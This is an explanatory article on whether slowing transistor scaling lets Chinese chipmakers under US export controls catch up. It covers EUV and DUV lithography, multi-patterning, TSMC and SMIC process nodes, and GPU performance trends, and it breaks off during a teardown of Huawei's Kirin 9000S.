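# Slowing transistor scaling and whether chipmakers under export controls can catch up

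## Process nodes, export controls and the case for catching up

For sixty years, chipmakers have made computers faster and cheaper mostly by shrinking the transistor, the tiny electrical switch in every digital circuit. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling each year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, has since slowed further. The United States and its allies have cut China off from the most advanced chipmaking machines and from many of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), so a Chinese firm that wants to build such chips at home has to use older equipment. That handicap might shrink by itself if the newest equipment brings less and less advantage, but people who study the controls disagree about how much it will shrink.

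### How an AI chip is made

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin polished disc that manufacturers slice from a bar of nearly pure silicon. According to ASML's *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps*, the factory, or fab, then lays down a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist, prints a pattern in that layer with light, etches away the unwanted material and alters the silicon's electrical behaviour with charged particles. It repeats this cycle dozens of times, building each layer on top of the last. Then it cuts the wafer into separate pieces of silicon called dies and packages the ones that work. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

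The printing step, lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. A fab without EUV can still make lines too fine for a single DUV exposure by patterning one layer in several steps. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes more machine time and creates more opportunities for defects.

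An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory dies, which hold the data. Because AI models move enormous amounts of data, most leading AI chips place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the logic, and the package joins them into the finished product. Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race* describes how Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the early ChatGPT boom, connects a graphics processor directly to six HBM chips.

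The American company Nvidia designs the H100, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. TSMC is the world's largest foundry, meaning a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. The arrangement is similar in China, where Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, designs phone processors and AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned foundry, manufactures them. Foundries buy their equipment from toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each, according to the historian Chris Miller in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

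Foundries sell each generation of manufacturing under the name of a process node, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". Until the mid-1990s, the number matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* recounts that gates then shrank faster than the node numbers, so that the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and that gates eventually stopped shrinking. The node numbers kept falling, and IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* reports that nothing in a 7 nm chip is that small. In *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial for the research firm TechInsights, Linley Gwennap complained that both leading foundries had let customers advertise "4nm" chips made on a 5 nm process.

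So a node name indicates little more than a generation's place in the sequence. Transistor density, measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better basis for comparing producers.

### What the controls block

American controls on China's chip industry cover finished chips, the tools for making them, and memory. A country that can no longer buy AI chips can try to make its own, but only if it has the tools and memory.

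A tool came first. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. American officials wanted to stop the sale and found that they had no legal hold on it, since US-made parts came to less than 25% of the machine's value, the level at which Washington could have required a licence of its own. So they lobbied. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* described the campaign in January 2020: at least four rounds of talks, a personal appeal by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and an intelligence report that Rutte received at the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired unused on June 30. The Dutch did not renew it, and China has had no EUV machines since. That should, in principle, keep Chinese fabs from making chips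 at the 3 nm and 2 nm nodes, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

Huawei next lost access to TSMC, the foundry that made its chips. The Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, so exporters needed a licence to send it American goods. Huawei got around this by designing more of its own chips and having TSMC make them. In May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule that required foreign foundries using certain American equipment to get a licence before making Huawei's designs. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, its second-largest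 customer, after May and had announced that shipments would end in mid-September. In August the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei bought, whoever had designed them.

This blocked finished chips for one company, Huawei, and the damage was severe. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Some chips still reached Huawei. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that Huawei had ended up with chips made for another customer, and it halted shipments to that customer, as Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported. According to Miller in AI Frontiers, Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company.

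SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020, on much looser terms. Commerce would apply a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any items meet that test, because most machines that can make 10 nm chips can also make 14 nm chips. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse over 90% of their equipment when moving from one node to the other. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 Commerce approved licences for nearly $42 billion of sales to SMIC. The listing definitely blocked little besides EUV machines, which the Dutch were already withholding.

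In October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from individual Chinese companies to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) covered both finished AI chips and the tools used to make chips. It required licences for goods going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory past set thresholds, and it restricted the help that American engineers could give such fabs. Japan and the Netherlands, the other makers of advanced tools, soon introduced similar limits. Within months, Nvidia found a gap in the rule on finished chips, which applied only to those that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It sold Chinese customers versions of its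 A100 and H100 with that speed cut to 400.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) replaced the link speed test with a limit on performance density, meant to prevent future workarounds. The new rules also covered more types of chipmaking tools and extended the chip restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

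The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to memory in December 2024, as it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the new limits covered every high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack then in production, including stacks from outside the United States that met the rule's criteria. Huawei was vulnerable because it was buying or smuggling most of the HBM for its AI processors from abroad. The same package added controls on 24 types of tool and blacklisted 140 more organisations. It also restricted software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips, a sign that American officials took the older-tools route seriously. Policy on finished chips later loosened in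 part. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses.

### The argument that the lead will shrink

Chiang Shang-yi ran research and development at TSMC and was worrying about the end of Moore's law as early as 2009. In late 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that the slowdown "will likely give those trailing behind" a chance to catch up, and named China as an example. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights compared it to a footrace in which the leader can run no faster and the others draw level. Wu Hanming of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called it a good opportunity for his country. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

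1. Each new node adds less than the one before it.
2. Older tools, DUV machines above all, can still reach a useful transistor density.
3. More silicon, better packaging and faster networking can make up for what the transistors lack.
4. A producer can do all of this in volume.

If all four hold, the lead of the best-equipped producers shrinks even though the controls stay in place.

The performance gap between two chipmakers can narrow while the lag in nodes stays the same, because the gap also depends on how much each node improves performance. Suppose every node multiplies performance by the same factor, *g*. The chips of a producer *k* nodes behind are then weaker by a factor of *g* to the power *k*. With a lag of two nodes, the leader's chips are four times as good if *g* = 2, but only 1.7 times as good if *g* = 1.3.

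The premises also concern different gaps. Smaller gains per node and the reach of DUV are relevant to transistors, while packaging and networking are relevant to the finished chip and the clusters that data centres build from it. Volume is relevant to total computing output, where a producer with respectable chips could still be far behind because it makes few of them.

In 2023, advanced packaging looked especially promising as a way for China to catch up. Chiang had persuaded TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, to put $100 million and 400 people into packaging in 2009 as a hedge against slower transistor scaling. No customer would pay for the technology for two years, but by 2023 TSMC was using it to package Nvidia's H100. Packaging requires less exacting equipment than printing transistors, and an executive at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that sales of packaging tools to China faced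 practically no restrictions at the time. An executive at Kinsus, a supplier of chip substrates, thought advanced packaging could lift 7 nm chips to the performance of 5 nm or even 3 nm ones. David Ma, who runs a company that builds chip plants, called packaging "another shortcut opportunity" for China.

### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei turned this industry discussion into a political one when it launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC manufactured it on its 7 nm N+2 process. The export controls had aimed to keep SMIC well short of 7 nm. Chinese state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

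Engineers had less reason to be surprised. TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nm without EUV by 2018, and SMIC had been selling a simpler 7 nm chip for cryptocurrency mining since at least July 2022. CSIS called the phone's processor a legitimate breakthrough that narrowed the gap with the leaders without closing it, but warned against concluding that the controls were useless because they had not achieved everything. SMIC still depended on foreign machines, and CSIS's industry sources said that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs.

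American officials responded that they had no evidence that SMIC was making 7 nm chips at scale, and some analysts doubted that the process could be profitable without EUV. Manoj Harjani, in a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought cost might matter less than these analysts supposed, because a government with enough at stake will pay it. He was more doubtful about using DUV to reach 3 nm, because he expected very low yields that could make this impractical.

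Two weeks after the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the boldest reading. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in the subtitle that US sanctions had failed, and they made the case for older tools, packaging and volume together. They judged that DUV multi-patterning could reach more than 130 MTr/mm², a 5 nm class density, and expected such a chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%, but since lithography made up only about 30% of the cost of a 5 nm process, the total would rise by about 20%, before any yield loss. They also argued that advanced packaging and China's strong optics industry, which supplies the links between chips, would keep the country's AI hardware competitive even if SMIC never got past 5 nm.

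To estimate volume, Patel and colleagues took ASML's rating of 330 layers an hour for its latest DUV machine of the relevant type and halved it to be cautious. SMIC's 7 nm process took about 60 lithography layers, so a machine running nonstop at 165 layers an hour could complete roughly 2,000 wafers a month. The 15 machines that they had heard were going into SMIC's first 7 nm fab could complete about 30,000. They calculated that this would be enough for over 10 million working H100-sized dies a year, even if half of all dies were defective. They acknowledged that the machine count came from industry talk.

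### Thompson's condition

Ben Thompson reached the opposite conclusion from the same phone in *China Chips and Moore's Law*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in October 2023, the week of the new chip rules. He agreed that SMIC's 7 nm chip was no surprise, and thought that SMIC was almost certainly not making it economically. But he thought Washington had set its limit at the wrong node. Tools good enough for 10 nm had already proved good enough for 7 nm, so the limit that mattered was 5 nm, where TSMC had first needed EUV.

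He wrote that the chip ban would not bring immediate benefits and makes sense only "if Moore's Law continues to exist", because only then will the chips of five or ten years' time be so much faster and cheaper that being shut out of them hurts. Chiang and Thompson both accept that the lead depends on continued progress at the frontier, but Chiang expected that progress to fade, while Thompson expected it to continue.

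Thompson's evidence was a table of TSMC's nodes. For each he divided the price of a wafer by the number of transistors that fit on it, which gives the price of a billion transistors. He cautioned that the figures for older nodes were only roughly right. The rows from 28 nm onward are these:

| TSMC node | Year | Density (MTr/mm²) | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
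| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 52.5 | $5,992 | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (N3B) | 2023 | 197.0 | $20,000 | $1.44 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

The price per transistor rose twice, at 20 nm and at 5 nm. Thompson attributed the first rise to double patterning, which TSMC introduced at 20 nm and which doubled the time each wafer spent in its lithography machines. He attributed the second to the expense of the first EUV machines. Each time, the price fell at the next node by more than it had risen. He concluded that transistors were getting cheaper again and that only producers with EUV would benefit.

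The essay also contains a point that supports the other side. AI is "embarrassingly parallel", meaning that its work splits into many small calculations that processors can do at the same time. More processors therefore give more performance, as long as fast links keep them supplied with data. Stratechery used this to explain why AI needs scale as well as good chips, and why Nvidia's chips with slower links still mattered. The same property makes it conceivable to replace one strong chip with several weaker ones. Thompson did not pursue that idea. He focused on the longer term, writing that the results that mattered were not a smartphone in 2023 "but the capabilities of 2030 and beyond".

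## How much each new node still adds

Whether Chiang or Thompson is right about the frontier depends on which kind of progress counts. A new node can fit more transistors on a chip, make them switch faster, cut the power they use and lower the price of each one. For about thirty years, new nodes brought all four gains together. The gains now come at different rates, and improvements in density and price per transistor have slowed sharply.

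### Why the gains once came together

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. That factor is traditionally about 0.7 from one node to the next. The transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on a chip. Each switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run about 40% faster. A transistor's power depends on its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt, which shrinks with its size), the square of the voltage and the switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half. Because each transistor uses half the power in half the area, a chip with twice as many runs no hotter than the old one. If a wafer costs the same to process, each transistor also costs half as much.

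In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2018) traces the steady fall in manufacturing costs back to the mid-1960s. Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year on average while new nodes kept coming on schedule.

Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. At very low voltage, a transistor does not switch off completely and leaks current, which wastes power even when it is idle. Chipmakers could still shrink transistors, but running them all faster would have overheated the chip. Since then, foundries have quoted the gain from a new node as either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed. Later, when finer lines began to need multi-patterning and then EUV, the price per transistor stopped falling in step with rising density.

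### TSMC's gains since 7 nm

Most of the density, speed and power figures below come from TSMC's current guide to its processes. The N3E figures come from its guide for smartphone chips, and the 5 nm figures come from a 2019 conference paper in TSMC's *Logic*. N3E and N2P are versions of the 3 nm and 2 nm nodes, and A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the nodes that follow.

| Step | Production | Logic density | Whole-chip density | More speed, or less power | Price per transistor (estimates) |
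|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | 2018 | 3× | – | 30% or 55% | down 26–47% |
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 2020 | 1.84× | about 1.5× | 15% or 30% | between down 16% and up 20% |
| 5 nm to N3E | 2023 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 20% or over 30% | down 4–25% |
| N3E to N2P | 2026 | 1.2× | 1.15× | 18% or 36% | flat to down 7% |
| N2P to A16 | 2026 (target) | – | up to 1.1× | 8–10% or 15–20% | unknown |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | over 1.2× | – | up to 15% or 30% | unknown |

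TSMC's 7 nm process ramped up in April 2018, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update*, and its first 2 nm process followed in the second half of 2025. Over those seven and a half years, the gains in logic density compound to a factor of 3.5, or about 18% a year. Nearly half of that progress came from the move to 5 nm. Between 2020 and 2025, logic density grew by only about 13% a year, enough to double every six years.

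Whole chips gained less, because they also contain on-chip memory (SRAM) and analog circuits, which shrink more slowly than logic. TSMC's "chip density" assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*. At 5 nm, SemiWiki reported, SRAM density rose by a factor of 1.35 and analog density by 1.3, which lowers the average to about 1.5. At N3E the basic SRAM cell did not shrink at all, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, and the densest real chips gained only about 35%. On TSMC's mix, density grew by less than 8% a year between 2020 and 2025. TSMC has also come to use "full node" for smaller gains. In 2019 it called the 5 nm process a "full node scaling", and in 2024 it described 2 nm as a "full node benefit" with a chip density gain of a little over 15%.

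Power savings have held up much better. From 7 nm to N2P, they add up to a cut of nearly 70% at the same speed, so a chip does about three times as much work per watt. Work per watt has grown roughly 15% a year, with no clear decline in the gains from one full node to the next. These are the seller's own figures, though, and some estimates are lower. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on AI chips at older nodes, uses scaling estimates in which transistors switch 12% faster at 3 nm than at 5 nm but use the same power.

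The price estimates are the least certain. Those up to 3 nm combine Thompson's table with *Defying Moore*, which differ on whether 5 nm transistors cost more or less than 7 nm ones. For 2 nm, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives a wafer price of about $30,000, compared with $25,000 to $27,000 for 3 nm. The higher logic density of 2 nm roughly cancels that increase. The reported 3 nm prices are well above the $20,000 that Thompson used. At $25,000 a wafer, a billion N3E transistors would cost $1.64 instead of $1.31, and most of the drop from 5 nm that he took as a sign of renewed progress would disappear, unless 5 nm wafers have also become more expensive.

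Other estimates show no decline. Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm, according to Zvi Or-Bach, who had predicted this in 2014 and runs a company that develops stacked chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the cost in Shah's chart as flat or even rising. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that costs have risen over three node generations up to A16. Foundries publish little that could settle the matter, and an older article by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, relayed a warning that every chart of rising costs then in circulation came from a single modelled report. But even in Thompson's table, the price fell by only about 5% a year between 2011 and 2023, compared with 20% to 30% a year earlier on.

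Customers still pay for new nodes, but cheaper transistors are no longer the main attraction. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that faster and more efficient transistors, and room for more specialised circuits, justify the expense.

### Time lag and performance gap

Slower progress changes what it means to be behind. The rule that gives the gap for a lag in nodes also works for a lag in years. With *g* now standing for the frontier's improvement per year, a producer *L* years behind faces this performance gap:

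gap = *g*^*L*

If density doubles every two years, *g* is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and a five-year lag means a 5.7-fold gap in density. At 15% a year, close to TSMC's recent pace in logic density, the same lag means a 2-fold gap, about a third as large.

The same formula also converts a density gap between foundries into a lag in years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's N3P process at 224 MTr/mm², about twice the density of SMIC's best process in mass production. At the recent pace of 15% a year, a twofold gap is a lag of about five years, compared with two years if density doubled every two years, as under Moore's law.

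A slowdown at the frontier also takes time to narrow the gap, because the gap reflects all the gains of the past *L* years. Suppose density had been doubling every two years and growth then dropped to 15% a year. A producer with a five-year lag would face a 5.7-fold gap on the day of the change, a 3.7-fold gap two years after it, and a 2-fold gap five years after it.

All of this assumes a constant lag. To stay five years behind, a trailing producer must each year match the improvement the leader made five years earlier, when progress in this example was faster. If its tools cannot manage that, the lag grows. If the producer stayed at one density while the leader gained 15% a year, a 2-fold gap would become a 4-fold gap in five years.

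### AI chips have improved faster than transistors

The main objection to the first premise is that finished AI chips have improved far faster than the transistors in them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given his name to "Huang's law", which in its 2024 version credits the company's chips with a thousandfold gain in eight years. The P100 of 2016 could do 19 trillion operations a second, and the B200 of 2024 could do 20,000 trillion. Nvidia used TSMC's 16 nm process for the P100 and an enhanced 5 nm process for the B200, so a rough breakdown is possible:

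| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers of 4 bits in place of 16 | 4 |
| Skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity") | 2 |
| Two dies in place of one | 2 |
| Higher logic density, by TSMC's figures | 5.5 |
| Everything else: matrix units, larger dies, more power, faster clocks | about 12 |

Shorter numbers are less precise, but they save work because a circuit for 4-bit arithmetic is smaller and moves less data than one for 16-bit arithmetic. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the operation that AI models perform most. The last row is what remains after the other rows are accounted for, so it includes any errors in them. It also includes some of the node's contribution, since more efficient transistors make higher speeds practical. Still, density alone accounts for a factor of 5.5 out of about 1,000.

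In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) consider Huang's law misleading because it rests on five chips and counts the move to number formats with fewer bits as ordinary progress, although the number of bits cannot keep halving. The MIT group's study covers 102 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, from the first models of the mid-2000s to the B300 of 2025. They collected each chip's advertised peak performance, using the figure for its matrix units if it had them. They kept the number formats separate and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. For early chips without 16-bit hardware, they used the 32-bit figure.

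| Measure | Growth per year, all 102 GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% |
| 32-bit performance | 51.4% | 1.67 | about 58% |
| 64-bit performance | 20.1–40.1% | 2.05–3.79 | 41.2% |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% |
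| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% |

At 62% growth a year, a five-year lag means an 11-fold gap, compared with roughly 2-fold for logic density. Part of the difference comes from Nvidia's focus on AI. Performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need but AI mostly doesn't use, has grown far more slowly, and Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300 to make room for AI arithmetic.

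The 62% figure may overstate the underlying pace. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, a rate at which a five-year lag means a gap of less than 5-fold. Epoch AI included a wider range of devices and tracked matrix units separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that matrix units and other arithmetic circuits should be counted together because they compete for the same space on a chip. This fairly describes what buyers got, but it includes a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units in 2017. Buyers also paid more, so 16-bit performance per dollar rose by only 41% a year, though that figure leaves out about a third of the GPUs because their prices were missing. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic performance, and a chip that has to wait for data does not reach its peak.

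The study then estimates the gap that the American export rules would create if they worked as intended. The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The B300 can do 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 56,000. Under the 2022 rules, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which matched the H100 in TPP, and the gap to the B300 would have been 3.54-fold. Under the stricter rules in force in 2025, the best chip Nvidia could export was the H20, and the gap was 23.6-fold. The December 2025 decision to license the H200 brought the gap back to 3.54-fold and cut the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold.

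These figures compare Nvidia's best chip with the best one it is allowed to sell to China. They leave out smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and chips made by Chinese firms, and they don't account for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap would last, and they cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution. That example concerns the eventual spread of a technology, so it is weak evidence about a lead of a few years.

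The 3.54-fold gap is also good evidence for the objection, because Nvidia uses versions of TSMC's 5 nm process for both the H200 and the B300, so almost none of the gap comes from a new node. On 8-bit numbers the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast, and its two dies account for a factor of 2. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 1.55, comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, which would leave TPP unchanged, but on the B300 it more than triples the speed.

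A new node can also speed up real AI work less than its transistor figures suggest. *Defying Moore* models this by dividing a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth or other delays. For large language models, the kind behind chatbots, it assigns 64% to arithmetic, 26% to memory bandwidth and 10% to other delays. Moving a chip of the same size from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, by packing in 6.7 times as many circuits and running them about twice as fast. But the memory part would take as long as before, so the whole program would run only 2.9 times as fast. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm would make it only 1.45 times as fast.

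The model did fairly well when its makers checked it against two real Nvidia chips. It predicted a 2.3-fold speedup on a language model called BERT, and they measured 2.1. The result depends on holding memory bandwidth fixed, whereas Nvidia normally adds faster memory to each new generation. *Defying Moore* also promotes its own 12 nm chip design, so its authors had an interest in finding that nodes matter little. Their estimate helps isolate the node's share of progress but would be a poor forecast of how much better the next chip will be.

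### Which gains slow with the node

Logic density, on-chip memory and the price of a transistor all depend directly on the node, and improvement in all three has slowed, so the first premise holds for them. Energy efficiency also depends on the node, but it is still improving by about 15% a year according to TSMC's figures, so a producer with older tools keeps falling further behind on electricity use even when density barely improves.

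Shorter numbers and matrix units come from chip design, and a designer can adopt them without EUV. A lead in these features can disappear quickly, as Nvidia's did over its American rival AMD. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AMD had access to TSMC's advanced nodes throughout, so its recovery doesn't show whether design can make up for worse transistors. Once both sides have the same design features, the difference in transistors remains. The gains from shorter numbers are also limited, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth rates they measured will continue.

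Adding silicon does not depend on a new node either, and it has no such fixed limit. But it takes proportionally more money and electricity, and a producer with less efficient transistors needs more of both to do the same work. As Epoch AI points out, the gains from density, larger dies and larger packages multiply, and Nvidia is pursuing all of them. If a trailing producer doubles the silicon in its chips and Nvidia does the same, the trailing producer is as far behind as before.

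## Printing 7 nm and 5 nm chips without EUV

Slower progress at the frontier helps a trailing chipmaker only if its own transistors keep getting denser. SMIC has to increase density using DUV multi-patterning, and by late 2025 it had slightly passed the density of TSMC's 6 nm process. Whether it can go much further depends on how many more patterning steps it can add before errors and costs outweigh the gain in density.

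### What one exposure can print

Chip engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. A pitch takes in one line and one gap, so half of it is about the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the angle of the light and the behaviour of the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

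The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. They reach it through immersion, keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With 193 nm light and k1 at its limit of 0.25, the half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, and the pitch is just over 71 nm. Fabs need some margin, so the practical limit for one DUV exposure is a pitch of 76 to 80 nm, at a k1 of 0.266 to 0.28.

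For EUV, the wavelength is 13.5 nm and most machines have an NA of 0.33, so the same formula gives a minimum pitch of about 20 nm. As with DUV, the pitch achieved in practice is much larger. In 2017, the Belgian research centre imec printed lines at a 32 nm pitch with a single EUV exposure, as its *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* recounts. SMIC's finest wires now have almost the same pitch, which is less than half the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print in a single exposure.

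### Halving and quartering the pitch

The simplest way past the limit is to print every second line, etch those lines, and then print the ones in between. This method is vulnerable to errors in overlay, the alignment of one exposure with another. Suppose the finished lines should be 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

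Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) uses a thin film to set the spacing instead:

1. The fab prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a temporary layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin, even film.
3. It etches the film straight down. This clears the flat surfaces but leaves film standing on both sides of each mandrel. These remnants are the spacers.
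4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. It uses the spacers as a mask and etches their pattern into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the first spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a run that started with lines printed at a 90 nm pitch, which gives a final pitch of 22.5 nm.

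The spacing now depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of a film (two films in SAQP), rather than on lining up two exposures. Fabs can control film thickness very precisely, but if any of these dimensions is slightly off, wide and narrow gaps alternate across the chip.

Spacers also form only long parallel lines, while a circuit needs short pieces of wire, so the fab has to use more masks to cut the lines. David Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software, describes SADP as a two-mask process, with one mask for the mandrels and one to block the unwanted pieces. The lithography specialist Fred Chen writes in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that SAQP can need five masks for a single layer, one for the mandrels and up to four for the cuts. The cuts, like the lines, are too close together for a DUV machine to print at once, so the fab has to divide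 them among several masks. Imec made the lines by SAQP and the cuts with one EUV exposure, an option that SMIC does not have.

Cutting the lines reintroduces overlay error. At a 32 nm pitch with lines and gaps of equal width, even an ideal cut can be only 8 nm off before it misses part of its own line or damages the next one, compared with 20 nm at an 80 nm pitch. Errors in the size of the cut and the position of the line reduce this margin, as does the machine's own error. The heise online article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives that error as 1.6 nm for the older DUV model approved for sale to China and less than 1 nm for ASML's newest.

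Making 7 nm chips without EUV takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Each step involves coating, exposing, etching and cleaning the wafer, so the extra steps keep it in the fab longer and increase the risk of defects.

### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and outsiders know them mainly from taking chips apart. SMIC used N+1 to make the cryptocurrency-mining chip of 2022. Until then, the most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14 nm. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Jason Abt of TechInsights explained that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but not the machines used to make it. He expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited.

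N+2 appeared a year later in the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights measured the phone's processor at 107 mm², only 2% larger than the 5 nm processor TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. But Huawei had dropped one of the earlier chip's three AI cores, probably to save space, so the similar size does not mean that SMIC had matched TSMC's density.

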